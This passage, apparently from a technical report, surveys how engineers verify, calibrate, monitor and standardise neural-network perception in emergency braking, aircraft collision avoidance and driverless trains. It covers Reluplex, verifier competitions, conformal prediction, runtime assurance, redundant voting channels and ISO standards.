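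*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and tried it on these networks. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a wrong output between the tested points. The table gives some of the Reluplex results.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
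| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The proofs for an intruder directly ahead rule out one kind of missed activation. Katz and colleagues also proved that one network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, which rules out one kind of false activation. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown. The developers could address this disagreement by retraining.

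These proofs cover only the networks and assume that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee the results.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 main sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems. Like the other leading tools, it computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the region where the bounds are too loose.

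| Problem set | Queries | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | All proved |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | 72 | 66 proved, 6 unresolved |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 proved, 77 unresolved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 36 refuted, 9 unresolved |

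Three tools solved every ACAS Xu query within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported. The winner did so once, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, never did. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in the transformer set, but its designers had removed most cases with a counterexample, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

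Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof might fail on a particular chip.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million parameters, far fewer than VGG-16, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. Finding a property worth proving is harder. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write down the region where an intruder is close and straight ahead, and take the right answer from the original table. SMIRK's images have 360,960 pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, conclude that methods like Reluplex suit only well-specified functions that a programmer could also write in ordinary code.

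For images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead, meaning that the output for a given image stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. In the transformer problems, ε was 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale.

A robustness proof doesn't show that the original output was right. If a detector misses a construction worker in an image, the proof shows that it also misses him in every slightly altered version. Ladner and colleagues list one network, trained to be robust, that classified 84 per cent of small test pictures correctly. With ε at 2/255, a verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and robust for only 66 per cent. For a network trained for changes four times as large, 57 per cent were classified correctly and 35 per cent were proved both correct and robust.

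Khlaaf and Ryan object that the size of the region around each image is arbitrary, and that nobody can list all the future images that would need a region. Proving robustness around every possible input at once would answer this, but Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

Independent changes to pixels are also a poor model of what happens on a road. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that many real effects have a much simpler structure. If a camera tilts, for example, thousands of pixels change together, and a single angle describes the change. One set of competition problems does cover camera movement, but over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h travels in half a microsecond.

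The property may also cover only one of the two errors. The YOLO queries check only whether at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence, so a detector that also drew boxes on empty road would pass.

Refuting a property with one counterexample shows that it fails somewhere, but not how often. Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers recognise 95 to 96 per cent of ordinary German test signs, yet the winning verifier found a harmful change for 36 of the 45 queries. A camera might almost never produce those exact changes. A single counterexample is enough to show that a component violates a deterministic requirement, but not whether it meets a limit such as 1 miss in 1,000 demands.

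### Putting a model of the camera in the loop

If engineers had a formula that turned the car's position into an image, they could state the property in metres instead of pixels. A verifier could then check the whole loop, from position to image to braking to the next position. No such formula exists for a real camera, so researchers train another network to take its place.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car that should stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They trained a world model, meaning a network that generates the images an environment would produce. Its inputs are the distance, the speed and a few physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and treated each cell as follows:

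- They simulated many drives from the cell. If any ended in a confirmed failure, they marked the whole cell as falsified.
- Otherwise, they bounded all the images the world model could generate from the cell, then all the distances the perception network could estimate, all the braking commands and all the positions a twentieth of a second later.
- They repeated this for each time step. If none of the possible positions was unsafe, the cell was verified.
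- Because the bounds get looser with every step, they also worked backwards from the unsafe positions for the cells that remained.

An earlier method left 38 per cent of cells unresolved on a greyscale version with an older kind of image generator. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells on that version, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464 in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. In colour, with their own world model, they verified 4,677 cells, falsified 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved after 550 hours.

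The verified cells are a stronger result than pixel robustness, because they concern whether the car stops. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and came from a simulator, and no theorem connects the world model to a real camera. A more accurate perception network was also harder to verify. In ten hours the method verified 120 cells with a simple network, but only 10 with a larger one that estimated distance more than twice as accurately.

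The property also does not cover false activations, since a car that braked fully at every image would still stop before the obstacle. To cover them, engineers would need a world model of roads without obstacles, including everything that might look like an obstacle.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a simpler model that generates one image for each position, which avoids image variations with no physical meaning. But a proof with one image per position can't show that the car would also stop in different light.

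Another approach is to prove that the rest of the system is safe if the perception error stays within a limit, called a perception contract, and then measure how often it does. For example, a car travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 27 metres. If it starts braking when it estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres, it provably stops at least 1 metre short of the obstacle. Only measurement can show how often the estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance.

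*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by weakening its safety guarantee when data from a new environment suggest that the assumed perception model no longer holds. Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods can't deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components and propose statistical guarantees instead.

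### When a score of 0.9 means 90 per cent

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the detections with a score of 0.9, about 90 per cent should be real. Developers can check this by grouping detections with similar scores and measuring what share of each group is real. If the scores don't match, developers can fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies.

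As noted earlier, the cost rule p > C_F / (C_F + C_M) needs calibrated scores. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write the same rule as

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

where λ is the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one miss. With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1. If only 2 per cent of the detections that score 0.1 are real, the detector produces 49 false alarms for each real object at that score, although the designer agreed to 9. If instead 20 per cent of those that score 0.05 are real, the rule discards detections with only 4 false alarms per real object, which the designer would gladly have kept.

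Calibration can also hide differences between conditions. Suppose that detections with a score of 0.9 are right 95 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at night, and that one in nine occurs at night. Overall, 90 per cent are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated on average even though it is dangerously overconfident at night.

A well-calibrated detector can also perform badly. If 1 per cent of images contain a pedestrian, a model that gives every image a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot distinguish the images that contain one. Calibration also cannot help when the detector produces no box for an object, because there is no score to correct. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which a correction reduced the calibration error in synthetic fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detections worse.

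### Conformal prediction with 999 cases

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring calibrated scores. Suppose that engineers want a detector to miss at most 1 per cent of pedestrians. They proceed as follows:

1. They collect 999 cases with a pedestrian that played no part in training.
2. For each case they calculate a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the detector's confidence. A pedestrian whom the detector barely notices gets a high score.
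3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. They multiply 999 + 1 by 0.99, which gives 990, and take the 990th smallest score as the cut-off.
5. In use, the system accepts a detection if its strangeness score is no higher than the cut-off.

The next pedestrian brings the total to 1,000 cases. If that pedestrian comes from the same source as the others and there are no ties, their score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The system misses them only if their rank is 991 or higher, which covers 10 of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of a miss is exactly 1 per cent.

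The argument requires no assumption about how the network works or how its scores are distributed, so it holds for a bad detector too. A bad detector gets a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms. In the earlier bell-curve example, the first model needs a threshold of 0.67 to keep misses to 1 per cent, and it then raises a false alarm in 25 per cent of decisions where there is no danger. The better model can use a threshold of 1.67, with false alarms in about 5 per cent. Engineers could instead apply the same procedure to cases without a pedestrian and limit false alarms to 1 per cent, but then the first model would miss 25 per cent of dangers.

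The 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the engineers might have collected. The cut-off from any one set has a 46 per cent chance of missing more than 1 per cent, and its true miss rate will usually lie between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is no more than 1 per cent, the engineers would have to set the cut-off at the 995th smallest score.

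The method needs large samples too. With 999 cases, the strictest possible target is 1 in 1,000, and a target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 cases. The cases must also match the requirement. A guarantee for single images has the same weakness as Pai's per-image target, because the misses may all fall on the same pedestrian.

### Who bears the misses

If wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of cases, a detector could miss all of them, detect everyone else and still meet a target average miss rate of 1 per cent.

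Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but a 1 per cent target requires at least 99 cases per group. With one group for each of the 59,049 combinations of conditions in the previous section, that comes to 5.8 million cases. If a group has only 99 cases, the cut-off is the highest strangeness score among them, so one odd case determines it.

The ranking argument also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Successive video images aren't exchangeable, and neither are calibration data from summer and images from a drive in November. When conditions change, the miss rate can rise above its target, as in the earlier example of signs in low sun.

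### What fewer misses cost in false alarms

An image can contain several objects, so a detector may miss some and find others. Conformal risk control handles this by limiting an average loss, such as the share of each image's objects that the detector misses. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use it to set a detector's confidence threshold, and then to choose how much to enlarge the boxes and how many possible labels to attach. With n images and losses L₁ to Lₙ between 0 and 1, the threshold must satisfy

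(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. For 999 images and a 1 per cent target, the losses may add up to at most 9.

Andéol and colleagues assume that a permissive enough setting brings the loss to zero. A detector that never produces a box for some objects breaks this assumption, and there may be no threshold that meets the target. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar failure in an earlier study of railway signals, which tried to meet its target by enlarging boxes. Two of the study's three detectors couldn't meet the target, because no amount of enlargement helps when an image has no box.

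Taylor and colleagues applied risk control separately to each weather condition and counted both types of error. They used an unmodified YOLOv8x detector and allowed it to miss 20 per cent of objects.

| Test images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | |
| Fog, rain, snow and sand | One for each condition | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
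| Night | Set on clear days | 28% to 36% | |
| Night | One for each night condition | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The separate thresholds met the theorem's guarantee. But a braking system could hardly use a detector that produces dozens of false boxes per image at night, even if many would probably lie outside the car's path. SMIRK's developers allowed one false positive in 1,000 images, though in a far simpler setting. No threshold can solve this problem at night because the detector's curve isn't good enough.

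Separate thresholds also require the car to know which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues found that the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not reliably identify fog. They therefore propose one rule for all weather. A second model uses 68 features of each box to estimate how likely the box is to be real. The designer chooses λ directly and so decides how many false alarms to accept. The rule does not yet have a guarantee on misses, but they plan to add one.

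The number of false alarms also depends on how clear the labels are. In a study that Taylor and colleagues cite, Hulsman and colleagues set the threshold of a lung nodule detector to limit misses to 10 per cent. The detector found 91 per cent of nodules that at least three readers had marked, with about two false alarms per scan. On the set with the least agreement between readers, false alarms rose to 118 per scan.

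Other methods try to relax the assumptions. Farinhas and colleagues give less weight to calibration cases that seem different from current conditions. On artificial data with sudden changes, this reduced the miss rate from 24.6 to 19.6 per cent against a target of 20. But their guarantee includes a penalty for how far conditions have shifted, and in practice nobody knows its size.

Blot and colleagues control the risk within groups without calibrating each group entirely separately. On images of polyps, their method found 90.6 per cent of the polyp area against a target of 90 per cent, and the share of the marked area that was polyp rose from 39.5 to 45.7 per cent. The method still assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable. As of November 2026, Taylor and colleagues knew of no study that had used either approach to set an object detector's confidence threshold in bad weather.

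## Can conventional safeguards around the model meet the requirement?

Engineers who can't prove that a model is correct can still limit the effects of its errors. They surround it with ordinary software, simpler controllers or extra sensors, and rely on those for safety. SMIRK's radar check and hand-written rules are examples.

A safeguard that can only block braking may prevent false activations, but it can't correct missed ones and may cause more of them. One that can only start braking may prevent missed activations, but may cause false ones. An "if and only if" requirement rules out both errors, and guarding against both takes safeguards that can block braking as well as start it.

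### Checking the model's inputs and outputs

The simplest safeguard is a plausibility rule, which compares the model's output with facts known in advance. If a detector reports that a pedestrian has moved 20 metres in a tenth of a second, which is 720 km/h, at least one of its detections must be wrong. A reviewer can check such a rule like any other code. But the rule catches only impossible results, so a shadow on the road with the size and shape of a pedestrian would pass.

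A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a component's inputs or outputs during use and can block or replace its action. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, call these mechanisms guards and describe three kinds:

- An environment guard checks whether conditions match those the system was built for. A photocell can tell that it is too dark to fly a drone, but recognising a subtly out-of-distribution image is much harder.
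- A health guard checks whether the model's answer is stable. One method repeatedly alters the parts of the input that influenced the answer most, and counts how often the answer stays the same.
- A behaviour guard compares the system's behaviour with permitted limits, such as a lower top speed in bad weather.

None of these three guards checks whether a pedestrian is present, so a network that consistently fails to detect a construction worker in good daylight could pass all of them.

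Out-of-distribution detectors also have a threshold, and setting it to reject more of the images that the model can't handle means rejecting more good images too. Bloomfield and colleagues describe networks that learn to output a confidence value along with each answer. That value isn't a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

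A monitor that can block the model determines the final output, so Bloomfield and colleagues want more assurance for monitors than for the learned component, and advise against using machine learning in them. SMIRK doesn't follow this advice, because its check for unfamiliar images is a neural network. In one test, that check increased the number of misses fourteenfold.

A monitor can also limit an action without vetoing it. For example, it could allow gentle braking when only the camera detects an obstacle, and full braking when radar also detects it. A false detection by the camera would then do less harm, but the car would brake only gently for a real pedestrian whom the radar missed.

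### Handing over to a simpler controller

Instead of just blocking the main controller, a monitor can replace it with a backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how this works when the main controller is a neural network, a person or anything else that engineers can't fully verify. In one common version, the monitor repeats three steps:

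1. It measures the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed.
2. It predicts what would happen if the backup took over.
3. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe with a small margin, the main controller continues. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Take a car approaching a wall at speed v, with a backup that brakes at a constant rate a. The car can still stop within the distance d if

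v² ≤ 2ad

No controller can prevent a crash once a car is two feet from a wall at 100 mph, so the monitor has to act much earlier. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 27 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels about 2 metres between checks, so the backup must take over about 29 metres from the wall.

Meeting the safety requirement now depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so engineers have to verify all three. The main controller can be less trustworthy because the backup takes over before the controller's mistakes become dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage for a learned component, since retraining otherwise puts much of the earlier test evidence in doubt. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence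 in the main controller, and see the backup as additional protection.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed physics. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and would then need about 95 metres to stop. A monitor that assumed a dry road would switch far too late.

An abrupt switch to the backup can itself do harm. To avoid this, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the pilot's commands with the backup's. Far from any limit, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the backup gets a growing share of control, up to all of it. They tested this on a modified F-16 fighter in 14 scenarios over five flights. The system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. In these flights the system supervised a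 human, and all the limits were on quantities that an aircraft can measure without recognising objects.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural network control systems.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

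The F-16 already carries a safeguard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It uses no machine learning, and the main controller is the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS rolled it level and pulled it up.

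Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, the system rolls the wings level, climbs at 5 g and then returns control.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The designers accepted in advance that missed activations in these situations could let an aircraft hit the ground.

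Aviation engineers call an unnecessary, untimely or disruptive intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) applies the term to both false alarms and manoeuvres that start too early. To find out what "too early" means, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by the time such a recovery starts.

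A braking system could copy this idea by waiting until an attentive driver would have braked, but it would work less well because a pedestrian, unlike a hillside, can stop or turn back in the last second.

One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. With the system off, every later danger would be a missed activation, so keeping false activations rare also helps prevent missed ones. The designers added a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying so that pilots would be less tempted to switch the system off.

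In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Its failure rate in similar conditions was probably below about 1 in 560 recoveries, by the earlier calculation for tests without errors. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, the most recent in July 2020. Neither the failure rate nor the number of saves measures how often the system intervenes without cause in ordinary flying.

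### Two channels that vote

Engineers can also run several detectors, or channels, side by side and combine their answers. Suppose two channels each miss 1 per cent of dangers and raise a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless situations. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same danger 0.01 per cent of the time, and both will raise a false alarm in 0.0001 per cent of harmless situations.

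If the system acts only when both channels detect a danger, a miss by either one is enough to prevent action:

- Missed activations: 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%
- False activations: 0.001² = one in a million

If it acts when either channel detects a danger, the effects are reversed:

- Missed activations: 0.01² = 0.01%
- False activations: 1 − 0.999² = 0.2%

Voting between two channels reduces either false or missed activations but increases the other, much as moving a threshold does. A third channel allows a majority vote, which can reduce both.

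These results depend on how independent the channels' errors are. The last two columns of the table assume that a tenth of each channel's errors have a common cause and affect all channels at once.

| Rule for acting | Missed, independent | False, independent | Missed, some shared | False, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.0001% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.11% | 0.19% |
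| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 0.12% | 0.01% |

When both channels must agree, false activations are 100 times as common as you would calculate by multiplying the two channels' rates. When either channel is enough, misses are 11 times as common as the same method gives. Redundancy therefore loses most of its benefit, while the extra misses under the first rule and the extra false activations under the second hardly change.

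Common causes of failure are easy to find. Two cameras can face the same low sun, and two networks can learn from the same badly labelled images. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each with precision and recall of 0.9, would raise both to 0.991. If the five always made the same mistakes, both would stay at 0.9. The researchers expect errors caused by rain to vary between sensors, which makes the errors easier to notice. An object missing from all the training data is a worse problem, because every sensor may consistently fail to identify it.

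In such a system, each channel may be much less reliable than the whole. The voter has to be very reliable, but it can be a short piece of ordinary code. The harder part of the safety argument is showing that the channels don't fail together.

### When the channels disagree

If one channel signals a danger and the other doesn't, the system needs a default. Designers can choose one easily if the system has a safe state, meaning a condition it can stay in without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state because the signalling system keeps other trains away. Stopping a press needlessly loses only production time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where a false alarm matters little because people can nearly always take the stairs.

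Blocking emergency braking doesn't put a car in a safe state. If the monitor rejects the detection of a real pedestrian and blocks the braking, the car keeps going and the monitor has caused a missed activation. The driver may still brake, but may not be watching the road, as the operator in Tempe was not. Always braking when a detection is in doubt isn't safe either, because a lorry close behind could hit the car.

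An ordinary aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to keep it flying, for example in a circle that the monitor has already checked for obstacles. This requires working sensors and controls.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three responses to an error in a learned component. A fail-safe system enters a minimal-risk condition, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to another component that can continue the task. A fail-degraded system continues more cautiously, perhaps at a lower speed and with a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. Slowing a car early leaves more time to resolve the doubt, and usually does less harm than a sudden stop if the alarm is false.

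### A freight train with six channels

Trains are a favourable case for redundancy because they have a safe state. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) asked whether an assessor could certify a freight train running on ordinary European lines with no staff on board. They concluded that certification was already feasible for freight and metro trains, but not for high-speed trains, because the evidence on obstacle detection stopped at 120 km/h.

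Their design confines safety-related learned components to perception, mainly obstacle detection. A conventional program, the kernel, determines the train's response. If the obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train to give the obstacle time to move, and stops the train if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the normal brakes, the kernel uses the emergency brakes. Engineers can verify these rules in the usual way, but the kernel can't brake for an obstacle that no detector reports, so the "if" half of the requirement still depends on perception.

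The design addresses this with pairs of channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. One might use a neural network and the other conventional image recognition. If either reports an obstacle, the voter passes on that safer answer. The failure estimate, which also appears in an earlier paper by Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, proceeds as follows:

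- **One channel.** They assume that it misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Published results suggested that neither type of channel yet had an error rate below 2 per cent.
- **One pair.** Both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
- **Per hour.** If an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day, a single pair fails at a rate of 0.0016 × 2/24, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Their limit is 10⁻⁷.
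- **Three pairs.** If the train proceeds only when all three pairs report a clear track, the rate is 0.0016³ × 2/24, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The final figure is almost 300 times better than the limit, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the results suggest "high confidence" in the detection function. That is too strong, because the calculation assumes both the miss rate and that all six channels fail independently. If all six channels missed the same obstacle once in every 830,000 obstacles, those joint misses alone would use up the whole limit. Ruling this out by testing would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. A single train meeting two obstacles a day would need 3,400 years to encounter that many.

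To check that two channels are independent, Peleska and colleagues propose identifying which pixels led each channel to its answer, then testing statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. One channel might recognise a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. But finding that the sets are unrelated doesn't show that the channels fail independently, because darkness can hide the wheels and the grille together. For fog, snow and sandstorms, Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images have degraded and raise an alarm, which can stop the train.

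The paper tests its method of analysing a network on handwritten digits because no public collection of railway obstacle images was available. It also notes that the European railway standard allows this argument from redundancy only for random hardware faults, so the paper turns to newer standards for the learned component.

The design lowers the miss rate but causes unnecessary stops. If each channel raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of decisions, about 0.6 per cent of decisions on a clear track would involve at least one. At ten independent decisions a second, the train would stop about every 17 seconds, so the system would have to wait for an alarm to persist before braking. Peleska and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the three pairs once the channels have improved. By their formula, each channel could then miss at most about 2.5 per cent of obstacles.

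### The FAME monitor

Yang and Wang built a monitor called FAME that checks a pedestrian detector for confident but wrong output. Engineers write a requirement with exact times and limits in a formal language, and a program turns it into monitoring code. In their experiment, any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent as much processor time as the detector.

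The test covered 200 scenarios in a driving simulator. In the 100 ordinary ones, the monitor raised no false alarms. In the other 100, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the requirement in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of those (93.5 per cent).

In one scenario, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian and had no record of him leaving the area. In another, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the confidence score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. The monitor also flagged this as a violation, although the detector never fully lost the pedestrian. An emergency stop in response would have been a false activation if the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement.

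The samples are small, so the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6 per cent for the false-alarm rate, or about one false alarm in every 28 ordinary scenarios. They counted alarms but didn't measure whether responding to them would have prevented collisions.

In both cases that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can apply that rule because its data specify which figures are pedestrians. On a real road, the monitor would need its own way to recognise pedestrians.

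### Perception for the monitor

The main objection to monitoring perception is that a monitor that could reliably identify pedestrians the detector had missed would be a better pedestrian detector, and engineers would have to validate it instead. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it gets the position of the ground from a map, but no map shows where pedestrians are.

The objection is weaker when the monitor has an easier task than the model. Radar can measure an object's distance and closing speed without identifying it. A radar backup could therefore brake for anything solid in the car's path, including a pedestrian the model had mistaken for a statue. But SMIRK's requirement forbids braking for anything except pedestrians, so engineers would have to change the requirement or accept more false activations. Radar can also report false targets and miss real ones.

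Comparing several sensors over time is another partial answer. Bloomfield and colleagues describe software that keeps a model of the surroundings and predicts what each sensor should report next. If one sensor's reading differs from the prediction, that sensor is probably wrong, but if many differ, the surroundings have probably changed. This method can reveal a pedestrian who vanishes in glare, but not one whom no sensor has ever detected.

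A monitor can be useful without catching every error. If a model misses 1 per cent of dangers and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses, only 0.1 per cent of dangers go undetected. Engineers have to measure the 90 per cent on dangers the model missed, because those may be hard for the monitor too. Showing a 90 per cent catch rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 such misses, all caught by the monitor. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, collecting them takes about 3,000 dangers, as many as testing the whole system directly against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Engineers can collect misses faster by adding fog or glare in a simulator, as Yang and Wang did, but the monitor may catch these more easily than misses on real roads.

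## What do the safety standards ask for?

Standards partly determine how much testing, proof and monitoring a developer has to supply. They are voluntary, but Nolte and colleagues point out that product laws typically require companies to keep up with the state of the art, which can include standards. Most of the documents on learned components are recent, and several are still drafts.

For road vehicles, three documents divide up the possible causes of an error. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason:

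- If a wire has broken or a programmer has made a mistake, the cause is a malfunction, which falls under ISO 26262.
- If every part works but low sun makes a shadow look solid, the cause is a functional insufficiency, which falls under ISO 21448.
- If the detector learned from too few images of such shadows, ISO 21448 still applies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds methods for dealing with the model and its data.

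Missed activations have the same kinds of cause. The fault behind Tesla's 2021 recall was a malfunction in which two chips lost contact. In Tempe, Uber's software worked as designed, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which is a functional insufficiency.

Two standards can apply to different parts of the same learned component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) assigns the trained model to ISO/PAS 8800 and the ordinary processing before and after it to ISO 26262. In SMIRK, the two neural networks would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the hand-written rules under ISO 26262.

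| Document | Status in December 2026 | How it deals with the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Published requirements (2018), new edition in draft | Grades each hazard and sets the rigour of development to match |
| ISO 21448 | Published requirements (2022) | The developer sets an acceptance criterion and shows that the function meets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification (2024), full standard in preparation | The developer argues that the risk from the AI system is acceptably low |
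| ISO/TS 5083 | Published specification for automated driving (2025) | The developer argues the same for the whole driving system |
| UL 4600 | Published US standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023) | The developer writes a safety case |

None of these documents sets a limit on how often a learned component may activate falsely or miss an activation.

The drafts are at an early stage. For the next ISO 26262, according to ISO, a working group has prepared a draft of Part 7, and ISO closed comments on a draft of Part 1 in March 2026. A full standard is also due to follow ISO's 2024 specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, were only a proposal in March 2026, and its definitions, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, became a registered project on 7 October, so the finished standard is probably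 years away.

### How ISO 26262 grades the two errors

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how common the driving situation is. A controllability score of 3 means that drivers or other road users would find the harm difficult or impossible to avoid. A total of 10 gives grade D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

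The scores in this table are assumed:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False full braking in traffic | 2 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Missed pedestrian, with a driver | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| Missed pedestrian, without a driver | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

False braking gets the highest grade here even though missing a pedestrian causes more severe harm. Cars are in traffic much of the time, and the driver behind may struggle to avoid a car that brakes suddenly. Pedestrians rarely step out in front of a car, and when they do, the driver may still brake.

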